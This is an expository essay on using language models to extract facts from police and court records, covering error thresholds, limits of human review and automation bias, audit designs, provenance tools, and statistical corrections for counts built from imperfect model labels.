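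Some false names, like Paul Mercer's, could pass the filter. If one in ten of Mixtral's 451 false names happened to match an officer in LLEAD, the filtered list would still contain 45 of them, more than the 31 true names.

Whether anyone acts on a name too early depends on who can see the table. A lawyer with an internal list of leads will open the file before naming anyone in a motion. But Ibrahim and Shah also wanted to add wrongful conviction information to LLEAD, which is public. The argument for recall justifies keeping a long internal list, but not publishing it.

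### The case for precision

In HRDAG's *Pulling Back the Curtain on LLMs & Policing Data* (2025), Shah explains that the California team put precision ahead of recall because of "the high cost we placed on incorrect outputs". The full argument seems to be this:

1. Once the database is public, anyone can copy an entry, and a correction won't reach every copy.
2. A wrong entry can attach misconduct to a person who committed none.
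3. A missing entry does less harm, because readers can still search the documents themselves.
4. Therefore, the team should publish an extracted fact only when it is very likely to be correct.

Publication carries a risk even though readers can ask the project to remove information, and some entries can cause more harm than others. A wrong incident date may only waste a few hours of a researcher's time, while a wrong "misconduct" label can damage a career. The team recognised this difference by having people review every case with that label.

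That review could remove false accusations, but it could not find misconduct cases the model had put in another category. The awards entry counts more than 2,000 misconduct cases and about 12,000 involving force, so reading all the cases in other categories would have taken several times as long. The team could use the hand-labelled sample to estimate how many misconduct cases the model missed. HRDAG's accounts don't give the recall or precision thresholds the team set, so outsiders can't tell how much completeness the team gave up under this policy.

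The best reason to tolerate misses in California is that users can search the documents. The search returns documents whose text contains the exact search term, so a deputy's name can still lead to a case that the model dated wrongly or put in the wrong category. This safeguard fails when text recognition has garbled the name, the agency has blacked it out, or the project has withheld the whole file. It also fails when a researcher uses the category filter to count misconduct cases without opening the documents. The website includes a warning about incomplete results and an instruction to check the source files.

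The two arguments are compatible, because one concerns a list of leads and the other a publication. One project can use a low threshold for showing an entry to its staff and a high one for publishing it. Suppose a team considers a miss 100 times as bad as having to do one check, and a false publication 200 times as bad, and that the checker is always right. The team should then drop entries whose probability of being true is below 0.01, publish those above 0.995 without a check, and have a person check everything in between. That could be a lot of work, but it uses the checkers' time better than either policy alone.

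### Liberty, reputation and safety

The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally as a ratio of harms, this means convicting only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 0.91. A police union could quote Blackstone to argue for precision, because a published accusation punishes an officer who may be innocent, while an innocence lawyer could quote the same line to argue for recall, because the innocent person suffering is the prisoner.

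The lawyer can also point out that Blackstone was writing about punishment. Detectives don't need to be 91% sure before interviewing someone, and neither do lawyers before opening a file. Publishing an officer's name beside the word "misconduct" isn't a verdict, but it is much closer to one than either of these.

A rule that weighs errors by the harm they cause also adds up harms that fall on different people. Failing to identify an officer harms the prisoner, and falsely accusing one harms the officer. If a redaction model misses an address, the harm falls on the victim, and a witness may be in danger if the table reveals that he spoke to the police. The people who set the threshold usually suffer none of these harms.

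Every threshold implies a ratio between the harms of the two errors, even if nobody can say how many damaged reputations equal a year in prison. A team that accepts entries above 0.5 has treated the two errors as equally bad, whether or not it discussed them. Stating the ratio, as the rule requires, at least lets a victims' group or a defence lawyer dispute it. A rough range is often enough. The choice between Sonnet and Haiku, for example, is the same at any ratio.

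A deeper objection is that some harms shouldn't be weighed against benefits at all. If all harms and benefits are added into a single total, enough small conveniences for researchers could outweigh the safety of a woman whose attacker doesn't know where she lives. She gains nothing from their convenience and never agreed to the risk. An expected cost calculation can give her safety a very large weight, but it can't represent the view that no amount of benefit to others justifies endangering her.

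### Separate limits for each field

A team can set separate error limits for each field and use instead of combining all errors into a single total. It decides the highest error rate it will tolerate in each case, and then finds as much as it can within those limits. A project that searches files for leads and publishes some of the results might set limits like these.

| Field | Use | Limit |
|---|---|---|
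| Officer's name as written | Internal search | Misses at most 5% of officers |
| Link to a personnel record | Publication | At most 1% wrong |
| Misconduct confirmed by the agency | Publication | A person has read the finding |
| Victim's address | Publication | Left in at most 1 file in 1,000 |

With a separate limit for each kind of error, good results on dates can't make up for leaked addresses the way they could in an average. Each limit also requires its own audit, and the one for addresses would need to find no address in about 3,000 published files.

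Limits still involve trade-offs. Halving the tolerated rate of leaked addresses will mean withholding more files that contain none, and somebody has to decide how low to set the limit. If a team can't meet a limit, it has to leave the field out of the public table or have people do the work. Three difficult entries show why the limits have to differ.

**A statement that helps the defence.** Suppose that Darnell Price, the witness on the invented page, told a patrolman on the night of the crime that he never saw the culprit's face. If the model misses that sentence, the prisoner may lose his best ground for appeal, whereas flagging an irrelevant sentence wastes a couple of minutes of a lawyer's time. The lawyer has to read every flagged passage, useful or not, so the model should flag a passage when its chance of helping is greater than the burden of reading one passage divided by the harm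 of missing a useful one. If missing one is as bad as 1,000 wasted readings, the lawyer should see any passage with more than a 0.1% chance of helping. Publishing the passage is a separate decision, because it could expose Price to retaliation.

For the redaction model, a positive is a passage to hide, such as an address. A miss can endanger a victim, so even the California project, which otherwise favors precision, needs high recall here. False alarms also do harm, and how much depends on what the project does with a flagged page. If a model wrongly flags one clean page in 200, and these errors are independent, a 200-page file with nothing sensitive in it has a 63% chance of at least one flag. A project that withholds the whole file whenever a page is flagged would lose most of its long files this way. Blacking out only the flagged passage would make each false alarm far less harmful, so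 the team could use a lower threshold. Pickoff-White told Current that the project was considering whether to publish redacted versions.

Suppose a report names "Officer J. Garcia" and the state employs four officers who fit. The model has almost certainly extracted the name correctly, but without other evidence, each officer has only a 25% chance of being the one in the report. Shankar and colleagues note that deciding whether two mentions refer to the same officer may require more context from the original documents. An innocence lawyer can use all four as leads, since one of them is probably correct. A public database that linked the report to all four would add an incident to the records of three officers who weren't involved. It should publish the name as written and leave the link blank until someone finds a badge number.

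A table can meet a 1% limit on wrong links and still have this problem. If 2% of officers have common names such as Garcia, Smith or Jones, and the model gets 40% of their links wrong but makes almost no mistakes with the rest, the overall error rate is about 0.8%. Nearly all the false histories would belong to the officers with common names.

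## What human review catches and what it misses

Publishing only the near-certain entries and sending doubtful ones to a person can still let errors through, because reviewers make mistakes. OpenSanctions, whose models had invented birth dates and family ties, has analysts review everything a language model extracts. An analyst sees the source text and the extracted entry side by side, and can edit the entry before accepting it. Some datasets have needed a handful of corrections and others hundreds. These corrections cover only the errors analysts caught, and OpenSanctions gives no estimate of how many they accepted by mistake.

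Suppose 4% of a table's 10,000 entries are wrong, and reviewers check every entry and catch 60% of the errors. They correct 240 of the 400 wrong entries and leave 160, so the error rate falls to 1.6%. Reviewers can also make correct entries wrong. If they do this to 1% of the 9,600 correct entries, they add 96 errors, and the table ends up with 256.

None of these figures includes omissions. If the 9,600 correct entries are 92% of those the documents should have produced, about 835 are missing from the table. A reviewer who sees only the table can't detect them.

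### Four ways to arrange a review

| People check | What they can find | What they will miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every entry, against its page | Wrong entries anywhere in the table | Omissions, unless they also read the pages for missing facts |
| Only uncertain entries | Errors the model had doubts about | Confident errors and most omissions |
| A random sample | The approximate error rate | Nearly all the individual errors |
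| Only entries that draw complaints | Errors that an affected person sees and reports | Errors that nobody affected ever sees |

Checking every entry is the most thorough arrangement, but at two minutes each, 10,000 entries would take one person about eight weeks.

Reviewers can save much of that time by checking only uncertain entries. CREST, a British centre for security research, describes a small model that fills gaps in police records using the short narratives officers write. When the researchers accepted only its more confident answers, they could process about 60% of records automatically with an error rate close to one in 20. At those rates, a collection of 15,000 records would have 9,000 accepted without a check, about 450 of them wrong. Reviewers could at least find out whether the error rate was still one in 20 by also checking a random sample of the confident answers.

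Reviewing a random sample gives an estimate of the error rate but corrects few of the errors. The estimate will also be too low if reviewers miss errors. A sample of 500 entries from the table above would contain about 20 wrong ones. Reviewers who catch 60% of them would find 12, report an error rate of 2.4% instead of 4%, and leave 388 of the table's 400 errors uncorrected.

Relying on complaints takes the least work, but they come only from people who can see the table. Paul Mercer, the employer whom the model called a detective, might find himself in a public database and object. But the prisoner whose record omits Officer Hollis won't complain, because he can't see that the name is missing. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence of accuracy.

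How much to check also depends on how long checking takes. In a test of an AI reviewer, *Counting the Bandages* (2026) assigned three minutes to each lookup in a company's accounts and ten hours to each missed error. Looking up all nine lines took 27 minutes, so a full check was worthwhile if the chance of an error exceeded 27/600, or 4.5%, assuming the check always works. For a person who catches 60% of errors, the threshold would be 7.5%. A false accusation does far more harm than the loss of ten hours, so the threshold for an entry about misconduct would be much lower.

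### The argument that review controls errors

Organisations often answer worries about a model's mistakes by pointing to the person who checks its work. City of Boulder, for instance, tells residents that an officer reviews and approves every police report drafted by AI, "ensuring accuracy and ownership of the information". The reasoning has four steps:

1. A person checks the output.
2. A person who checks a wrong output will notice the error.
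3. That person has the time and the authority to correct it.
4. Therefore, errors are under control.

It can be hard to tell whether anyone really checks. Boulder uses Draft One, software from the police equipment company Axon that writes reports from body camera audio. Officers must sign a statement that they have reviewed the draft. But the digital rights group EFF (2025) found that the software doesn't keep the original draft, so nobody can compare it with the final report to see what the officer changed. An Axon manager said the company didn't want to "create more disclosure headaches for our customers". Axon also told one police department about a bug that, on at least three occasions, had let officers get around the safeguards against submitting unread reports.

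Departments can have Axon's Draft One insert silly sentences, such as one about a flying squirrel, to test whether officers read the drafts. According to ACLU (2024), Axon's chief executive conceded that agencies had given "not-great feedback" on this feature. An officer who passes this easy test by reading the draft and deleting the squirrel might still overlook a "yeah" that meant "I'm listening" but that the software turned into agreement.

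### Do people notice the errors?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is.

The experiment that most closely resembles checking extracted facts is *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025). The researchers showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure supposedly extracted by AI, and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written these figures themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong.

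| Planted error | Share of participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| Mistyped or invented figure | 82% |
| Real figure from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| Figure that breaks a rule about what to count | 31% |

In a case file, the equivalent errors would be a misread badge number, a wrong attribution and a wrong category. If the four types of error were equally common, counting wrong year and wrong category separately, reviewers would catch about 67% of them, close to the 60% in the example. But only four of the seven scored tables contained an error, so each catch rate depends heavily on the particular table. More than half the suggestions were also wrong, and reviewers might pay less attention to a real table with one error in 25 entries.

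The 31% probably reflects a difficult rule more than deference to AI. Only 21% of participants accepted a correct suggestion in another table that required knowledge of the rules. Participants who deferred to the AI would have got that table right. The experiment also had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't separate automation bias from ordinary mistakes. For a project with the same problem, clearer definitions would probably help more than warnings about trusting AI.

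Some participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions and let more errors through, but they also wrongly rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared in the full statistical model. A small bonus for the best performers made no clear difference. The researchers had measured some participants' attitudes to AI a week earlier, and the more sceptical of these participants caught more errors.

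Medical studies show both larger failures and larger successes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggestion they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Reading a mammogram takes more judgment than checking that Mercer is an employer, which a reviewer can see by opening the right page. *For the record* cites evidence that review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. The doctors may have been helped by remembering what they had said, which a person checking a police report from 1988 can't do.

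*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared students at the US Military Academy with the general public, and both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed wrong advice. This is reassuring about false entries, but reviewers may also delete true ones. The experiment didn't test whether people notice what an AI system leaves out. *For the record* suggests that omissions are particularly hard to spot.

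### Time, authority and Green's critique

A reviewer who notices a mistake still needs time to open the file and permission to change the entry. A clerk with 300 entries to approve in a working day has about a minute and a half for each. If every rejection requires a written justification, approving an entry is also easier than rejecting it.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for such oversight. Green argues that most of the evidence suggests people can't reliably provide it. He also argues that requiring it makes faulty systems seem acceptable, creates a "false sense of security", and lets agencies and vendors shift blame onto junior staff.

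Green's main examples are predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, which nobody can check when the judge has to decide. A reviewer can check an extracted name against the page it came from. The evidence Green relies on may therefore understate how well people can check extracted entries, though not how well they can find omissions. His point about blame still applies. An officer who signs for an AI draft becomes responsible for its errors, whether or not anyone has measured how many errors officers catch.

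Green would keep human review but require an agency to justify in writing why it should use the algorithm at all, and to give evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the justification before the agency could adopt the algorithm. An innocence project doesn't need public approval for its internal list of leads, but it can produce the same kind of evidence by measuring how many errors its reviewers catch.

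### Planting known errors

A team can measure its catch rate by planting known errors in the review queue. Suppose it alters 100 correct entries in a copy of the table, and the reviewers, who don't know which ones, catch 60. The catch rate is 60%, with a margin of about 10 points. If the reviewers also corrected 240 real errors, the team can estimate that the table had 240/0.6, or 400, real errors and that 160 remain. Given the margin, about 105 to 235 could remain.

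The planted errors must resemble the real ones. At Beck and colleagues' rates, a team that planted only typing mistakes would measure a catch rate of 82%. If its real errors were all of the kind that people catch 31% of the time, and reviewers had corrected 240 of them, the team would estimate that about 53 remained, when the true number was about 534.

The team can test whether reviewers notice omissions by deleting some correct entries and counting how many the reviewers restore. It should make these deletions, and any planted errors, in a copy of the data and list every change, because a planted error that is forgotten could be published as an accusation.

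The same test works on a model that checks extracted data. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)*, a model failed to notice swapped columns, approved nine of ten wrong publication dates, and recognised only one of four random passages that the researchers had inserted.

### Blind double review

Two people can also review the same entries separately to estimate how many errors both missed. If reviewers A and B each find 240 errors, and 144 appear on both lists, then B caught 60% of the errors A found. If they worked independently, B's 240 should also be 60% of all the errors, which makes the total 400. Together they found 336, so an estimated 64 remain.

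Estimating the number of missed errors from the overlap between two reviewers' lists gives too low a figure if some errors are harder for everyone to catch. Suppose there are 400 errors, and each reviewer independently catches 90% of the 200 easy ones and 30% of the 200 hard ones. Each reviewer finds 240 errors, and 180 are on both lists. The estimated total is 320 (240 × 240 ÷ 180). The reviewers have found 300 between them, so the estimate implies that 20 remain, when 100 do.

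Blind review means that neither person sees the other's verdict. In an audit for *AtomCite* (2026), a system that checks page citations, two annotators saw only each claim and an image of the cited page, in a different order for each person. But if both reviewers see the model's entry, it can mislead them in the same way. Beck and colleagues warn that high agreement between such reviewers may overstate quality. A stricter test has people write down their own answer before they see the model's. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a measure of automation bias that uses this order and counts how often someone changes a right answer to match a wrong suggestion.

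To catch omissions, someone has to extract the facts without seeing the model's list. Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, propose that one person and one AI tool each extract the data, and that a second person compares the results. With the invented police report, the first person would list Hollis, the model would not, and the second person would see the difference and check the page. The comparison would not reveal an officer whom both had missed.

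Human extraction isn't a perfect standard either. *Core open science practices in major medical journals* cites a review that found error rates of 15% to over 40% when one person extracts data for medical reviews. Working in pairs reduces the errors but doesn't eliminate them.

### Making errors easier to see

Reviewers can check an entry much faster when it comes with its provenance, a record of the page and words that support it. The most useful form is a verbatim quotation with a link to the scanned page. If the entry "Paul Mercer, detective" appears beside the sentence identifying him as Price's employer, the reviewer can see the mistake at once. The tool in *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (2026) shows how closely each cell in a table matches the source text and can retrieve the three paragraphs most likely to support that cell.

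A model's own explanation of a fact it extracted is a poor aid to human review. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output too much, and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

Models can also cite the wrong passage, as Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) found in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*. They work with the California police records project, where journalists often read dozens of pages to check one answer. An engineer's keyword search made checking seven times faster but missed relevant passages and flagged many irrelevant ones. In tests on other kinds of documents, the researchers asked three models, all now old, to cite the sentences behind their answers, then posed the same question with only those sentences as input.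 This produced the original answer in 74% of cases for GPT-4o, 65% for GPT-4o-mini and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash.

One method removes text from the document as long as the model keeps giving the same answer. The remaining text, typically 3% to 12% of the document, is enough to reproduce the answer, but the answer can still be wrong. Eight people tried the method on documents that included a police report. They rated its excerpts from that report 4.1 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.1 for excerpts from an ordinary search. One excerpt named a man as both "involved officer" and "reporting officer", which left it unclear whether he had used force or only written the report. Reviewers need a way to see the surrounding text in such cases.

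The reviewer is best placed to resolve conflicts between sources, such as the two times given for when Price saw the photographs, so these conflicts should stay visible. Corrections should go into a new column or version, with the reviewer's name and the date, and never overwrite the original. Otherwise nobody can undo a bad correction or measure what the review achieved. Draft One has this problem.

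### ELICIT

*Optimising Human–Machine Collaboration for Efficient High-Precision Information Extraction from Text Documents* (Butcher, Zilka and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool called ELICIT. Several automatic methods each search a document for a passage that answers a question, such as whether a murder was premeditated, and suggest an answer. A person then reads the passages and chooses an answer. The methods were keyword searches and language models much older and smaller than today's.

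The researchers tested ELICIT on judges' sentencing remarks in British murder cases and on online chats between sex offenders and adults posing as children.

| Method | Recall, sentencing remarks | Recall, chats |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic, with no reviewer | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Reviewer, one suggestion from each method | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Reviewer, up to three suggestions from each | 0.78 | 0.75 |

On the sentencing remarks, the reviewer accepted a wrong answer in only five of 260 instances, but recall was just 0.56 with one suggestion from each method. Most of the missed answers were in passages the software hadn't shown. Allowing up to three suggestions raised recall to 0.78 and the time per document from 102 seconds to 227. The extra two minutes would be worthwhile for a project that must not miss an officer.

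The five mistakes came from misleading excerpts. In one, the judge said, "I cannot find that there was a lack of premeditation", and the reviewer chose "not premeditated". In the full passage, the judge found neither a lack of premeditation that would reduce the sentence nor enough planning to increase it. An excerpt short enough to read quickly can leave out the sentence that changes its meaning.

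Butcher and colleagues also tried sending only the least confident answers to the reviewer. This saved 40% of the reviewer's time but lowered precision by about 20% and recall by about 10%. They did the reviewing themselves, and people who know the tool less well and care less about its success might catch fewer errors.

### Police shootings in Texas

Texas requires police agencies to report every shooting that involves an officer, but the reports often leave important fields blank. Of the records of civilians shot, 57% lack information about a weapon and 22.5% lack the civilian's name. *Filling the Gaps in Police Shooting Data with an Agentic AI Pipeline* (Shin, 2026) describes a system that searches news articles for the missing facts. Shin, a volunteer with the Texas Justice Initiative, which publishes the data, had once tried to do the search by hand with a student and given up.

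The system searches for articles about an incident and keeps those that match its location and fall within five days of its date. A language model then extracts the missing facts, each with a link to the article and a verbatim quotation. If two articles give different values, or an article contradicts the state's record, the system reports the conflict and leaves the record unchanged. An early version sent the whole incident to a person whenever even one field had a conflict, and completed only 7.5% of records. The current version keeps the fields on which the sources match and flags the rest.

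Shin tested the system on 100 records not used in its development, hiding facts the state already had and comparing them with the system's answers. The system completed 70 records, meaning it extracted at least one field from each, and escalated the other 30 to a person.

| Field | Values extracted | Correct under loose matching |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 38 | 97% |
| Time of day | 31 | 94% |
| Civilian's age | 49 | 90% |
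| Outcome | 68 | 84% |
| Weapon | 42 | 79% |
| Civilian's race | 17 | 65% |

Shin reports that 84% of the 245 values were correct, which seems to be roughly the average of the six field rates. Pooling the values gives about 86%, or about 34 errors. The rate for race is based on only 17 values, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 38% to 86%. The measured rate was 35% until Shin fixed a matching rule that couldn't handle phrases such as "Hispanic/Latino male". Reviewers correcting entries one at a time might have fixed the results of this programming error for months without finding the cause.

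In 29 of the 30 escalated records, the system had found no relevant article, so the reviewer would have to start a new search. The 34 wrong values were among those the system had extracted, and a reviewer who checked only the escalated records would never see them. Accuracy was especially low in six records where the system had found only the outcome. Just 17% of those outcomes were correct, probably because the articles described other incidents. Sending every record with a single extracted field to a reviewer would take little effort and catch most of these errors.

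Reviewers are supposed to make the final decision on every value, but as of March 2026 Shin had not yet built the screen they would use. The 84% therefore applies to the system before human review, and nobody has measured how many of the errors reviewers would catch.

The system completed 50% of the records for Black civilians, 83% for Hispanic civilians and 75% for white civilians. When it found articles, its accuracy was similar for all groups, at 67% to 71%. Shin argues that the completion rate was lower for Black civilians because more of those in the sample were shot between 2014 and 2016, and many articles from those years have disappeared from the web. This is plausible, but Shin doesn't compare groups within the same years, and the system also completed only 47% of the records for 2022 to 2024.

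Reviewers wouldn't find this gap by checking the completed entries more carefully, because those entries are about equally accurate for every group. Shin found it by counting completed entries by race, and suggests searching court records and local newspaper archives for the incidents that the web no longer covers.

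## Counts and rates built on imperfect records

The Texas system completed fewer records for Black civilians than for others, so a count of its completed records would understate how many of the people shot were Black. Errors that look minor in a single record can distort a total, a comparison or a trend, and the size of the distortion depends largely on whether the errors cancel out.

Suppose a model reads 10,000 complaints and flags those that allege sexual misconduct. It flags 85% of the complaints that make this allegation (its recall) and correctly leaves unflagged 95% of those that don't (its specificity).

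| True allegations | Found | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 2,125 | 375 | 375 | 2,500 |
| 375 | 319 | 56 | 481 | 800 |

In the first row, the model gets 750 complaints wrong, but the total is still right. In the second, it gets fewer wrong, but the total is more than twice the true number because false flags far outnumber misses.

Errors distort comparisons between agencies even when the error rates are the same everywhere. If 2% of complaints at one agency and 10% at another allege sexual misconduct, the model will flag 6.6% and 13%, so a fivefold difference looks like a twofold one. A change in error rates can also create a false trend. If the true share stays at 3.75% but a clearer complaint form raises the model's specificity to 98%, the flagged share falls from 8% to 5.1%, and a police chief could report that allegations had dropped by more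 than a third.

### Correcting a total

Epidemiologists have the same problem with medical tests. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill, and gave a correction. If *π* is the true share, *r* is recall and *s* is specificity, the share flagged is

*q* = *rπ* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *π*)

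Solving for *π* gives

*π* = (*q* + *s* − 1) / (*r* + *s* − 1)

With 8% of complaints flagged, a recall of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95, that is

(0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.80 = 3.75%

The model would flag 5% of the complaints even if none contained an allegation, so only the other 3 percentage points are evidence of the true share.

The corrected figure is also uncertain because recall and specificity are estimates. The variance formula in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this. If the team measured recall on 100 complaints with an allegation and specificity on 400 without one, the margin of error is about 2.7 points, so the true share could be from about 1% to 6.5%. More than 90% of the variance comes from uncertainty about specificity. Checking more complaints that contain no allegation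 would therefore reduce the margin of error much more than running the model on another 10,000 complaints.

Edwards and colleagues give an example from an African health survey in which 5.3% of pregnant participants tested positive for HIV. The correction lowered this to 2.4%. The corrected figure had a standard error of 3.7 points, mainly because the estimate of specificity came from only 32 people.

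The formula can also give impossible answers. If the model flagged 4% of the complaints instead of 8%, the corrected share would be −1.25%. The most likely explanation is that specificity in this collection is higher than 95%. Correction also fails when the model flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model that monitored automated transactions with a recall of about 0.2 and flagged nothing in one batch. The paper points out that reweighting can't recover the true rate when there is no signal to reweight.

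### Borrowed error rates

Recall and specificity change with handwriting, forms and vocabulary, which vary by agency and year. Estimates from one agency or year may therefore not apply to another, even though recall and specificity, unlike precision, don't automatically change with prevalence.

Suppose two agencies both have a true share of 3.75%. The model's specificity is 95% at the first and 92% at the second, where officers write longer narratives. It flags 8% of complaints at the first and 10.9% at the second. If the team measured specificity only at the first agency and applied it to both, the corrected shares would be 3.75% and 7.4%, and the false gap between the agencies would grow from 2.9 points to 3.6.

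The correction magnifies errors because it divides any error in the numerator by *r* + *s* − 1, a measure of classifier quality called Youden's *J*. Here *J* is 0.8, so an error grows by only a quarter. If *J* were 0.2, the error would grow fivefold. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on models that marked other models' answers to exam questions. In biology, one judge had a *J* of 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. One biology comparison that used the same error rates for both models confidently favoured the wrong one.

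The remedy is to measure error rates separately in each group, which multiplies the human work. Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each group, with its uncertainty, before using the same error rates for more than one group. Even then, a sample may be too small to reveal a real difference. Correcting each group separately can also leave too much uncertainty to tell whether the groups differ. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected the results of two test conditions separately and found that the difference between them could be anywhere from −15 to +20 points.

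### Combining model labels with human ones

If people have read a random sample of the same collection, the team can correct the total without estimating recall or specificity. *Prediction-Powered Inference*, by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), gives this estimator for an average:

estimate = average model label on all records + average of (human label − model label) in the sample

Suppose people read 500 of the 10,000 complaints and labeled each one 1 for yes or 0 for no, as the model had. The model flagged 45 of the 500. It was wrong about 27 of those and missed three others, so the people said yes to 21. The human labels minus the model labels add up to 3 − 27 = −24, an average of −4.8 percentage points across the 500 complaints. The model flagged 8% of the whole collection, so the corrected estimate is 8.0 − 4.8 = 3.2%.

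The human labels alone would have given an estimate of 4.2% (21 out of 500). The new estimate is lower because, by chance, the sample had a larger share of flagged complaints than the whole collection (9% against 8%), so it probably also had a larger share of true allegations.

That adjustment is reasonable, but in this example it is too strong, since most flagged complaints are false alarms. *PPI++* (2023) acknowledges that with inaccurate predictions the original method can do worse than the human labels alone. It fixes this by multiplying the adjustment by a number *λ*, which it chooses to make the variance as small as possible:

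estimate = human average in the sample + *λ* × (model average on all records − model average in the sample)

A *λ* of 1 gives the original method and a *λ* of 0 ignores the model. The best value here is about 0.4.

| Method, with the same 500 human labels | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 3.0% | 2.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.2% | 2.2 points |
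| Human labels alone | 4.2% | 1.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, *λ* = 0.4 | 3.8% | 1.5 points |

The order of the two prediction-powered rows and the Rogan-Gladen row matches a theoretical result. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that in large samples prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction, and that, under their assumptions, the tuned version is the best available for yes-or-no labels.

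The gain from 10,000 model labels is still small, since about 700 human readings with no model would give the same margin as the tuned estimate. A more accurate model would narrow the margin further. If 30% of complaints contained an allegation and the model labelled 95% of all complaints correctly, with equal numbers of misses and false alarms, the margin would shrink from 4.0 points to 2.2. Getting to 2.2 points with human readings alone would take about 1,700 of them.

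Design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, extends the same idea to regressions, such as a comparison of agencies that allows for the year. It gives every record a corrected value:

corrected value = prediction + (human label − prediction) / chance of being sampled

Records that nobody read are assigned the model's prediction unchanged. In the example, each complaint had a 5% chance of being read, so the formula multiplies each difference by 20. Among those read, a complaint that the model wrongly flagged gets 1 − 20 = −19, and one that it missed gets 20. These values make no sense for a single complaint, but the average over all 10,000 complaints is 3.2%, the same as before. The analyst then uses the corrected values in the regression in place of the model's labels. If the team sampled handwritten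 complaints more heavily, dividing by each record's chance of selection gives the records the necessary weights.

The method can also train a second model to improve the predictions, rotating the training records so that no record's prediction comes from a model trained on that record's human label.

### When the combined estimate is valid

Neither method needs an accurate model, but both need a human-labeled sample in which every record had a known, nonzero chance of selection. An audit of another collection doesn't meet this requirement, nor does a set of files that lawyers happened to have. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* excluded its separate audit of 288 items for this reason. The prompt must also be final before anyone looks at the sample, unless the method trains in rotation.

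The result estimates what the human readers would have said if they had read everything. If they all overlook the same kind of allegation, the estimate will leave it out too. The margin of error also has to allow for clustering, and it relies on having enough human labels in each group of interest. With 20 human readings from a small sheriff's office, the estimate for that office will be little better than a guess.

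Skipping the correction is risky even with good labels. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, the labels were 90% accurate, yet the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. Treating every model label as fact made the intervals too narrow, and errors related to the characteristics under study shifted them away from the true value.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) found similar problems in real data. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, they repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the results. Even the best models, now a generation or more old, led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses. Missed effects were the most common error. The researchers could also make 94% of the nonexistent effects look statistically significant by choosing among the models and a few rewordings of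 the prompt. An agency or its critics could do the same with police files, so a team should commit to a model and prompt before it compares the groups.

Corrections reduced the false discoveries but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. This is a reason to collect more human labels rather than skip the correction, since the uncorrected results only looked precise. Researchers haven't settled which correction method is best. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) found that design-based supervised learning was usually more accurate than prediction-powered inference but sometimes gave erratic estimates that the researchers couldn't explain.

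### Vulnerable people in British police logs

British police forces want to know how much of their work involves people who are mentally ill, homeless, or dependent on drugs or alcohol. Relins and Birks (2026) tried to find out from 2,977 incident logs, which covered three months in one area of an unnamed force. Their study, *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, is one of the few to correct counts from police text and report how the correction changed them.

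The logs could not leave a secure computer, so the researchers used a small model, Llama 3 8B, and trained it on examples that GPT-4o-mini had produced from Boston police reports. They split long logs, for a total of 3,850 segments. For each indicator, the model first quoted any evidence in the segment and then graded its strength. It did this five times, and the researchers combined the votes into "no evidence", "uncertain" or "strong evidence".

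One person then reviewed 250 segments. For every indicator, at least 96% of the model's "no evidence" labels were correct. Its "strong" labels were nearly all correct for three of the indicators, but the reviewer upheld only 16 of the 34 for substance misuse. The reviewer upheld only about a quarter of the "uncertain" labels. The model's mistakes included treating a hotel stay as a sign of homelessness, a hospital visit as a sign of mental illness, and drinking as drug use.

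To correct the totals, the researchers ran a simulation. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew 250 reviewed segments at random, with repeats allowed, and calculated how often the reviewer had changed each label. They then changed labels across all 3,850 segments at those rates and counted the logs with any evidence. They used the spread of the 10,000 counts to set the intervals.

| Indicator | Logs flagged by the model | Corrected | 95% interval |
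|---|---|---|---|
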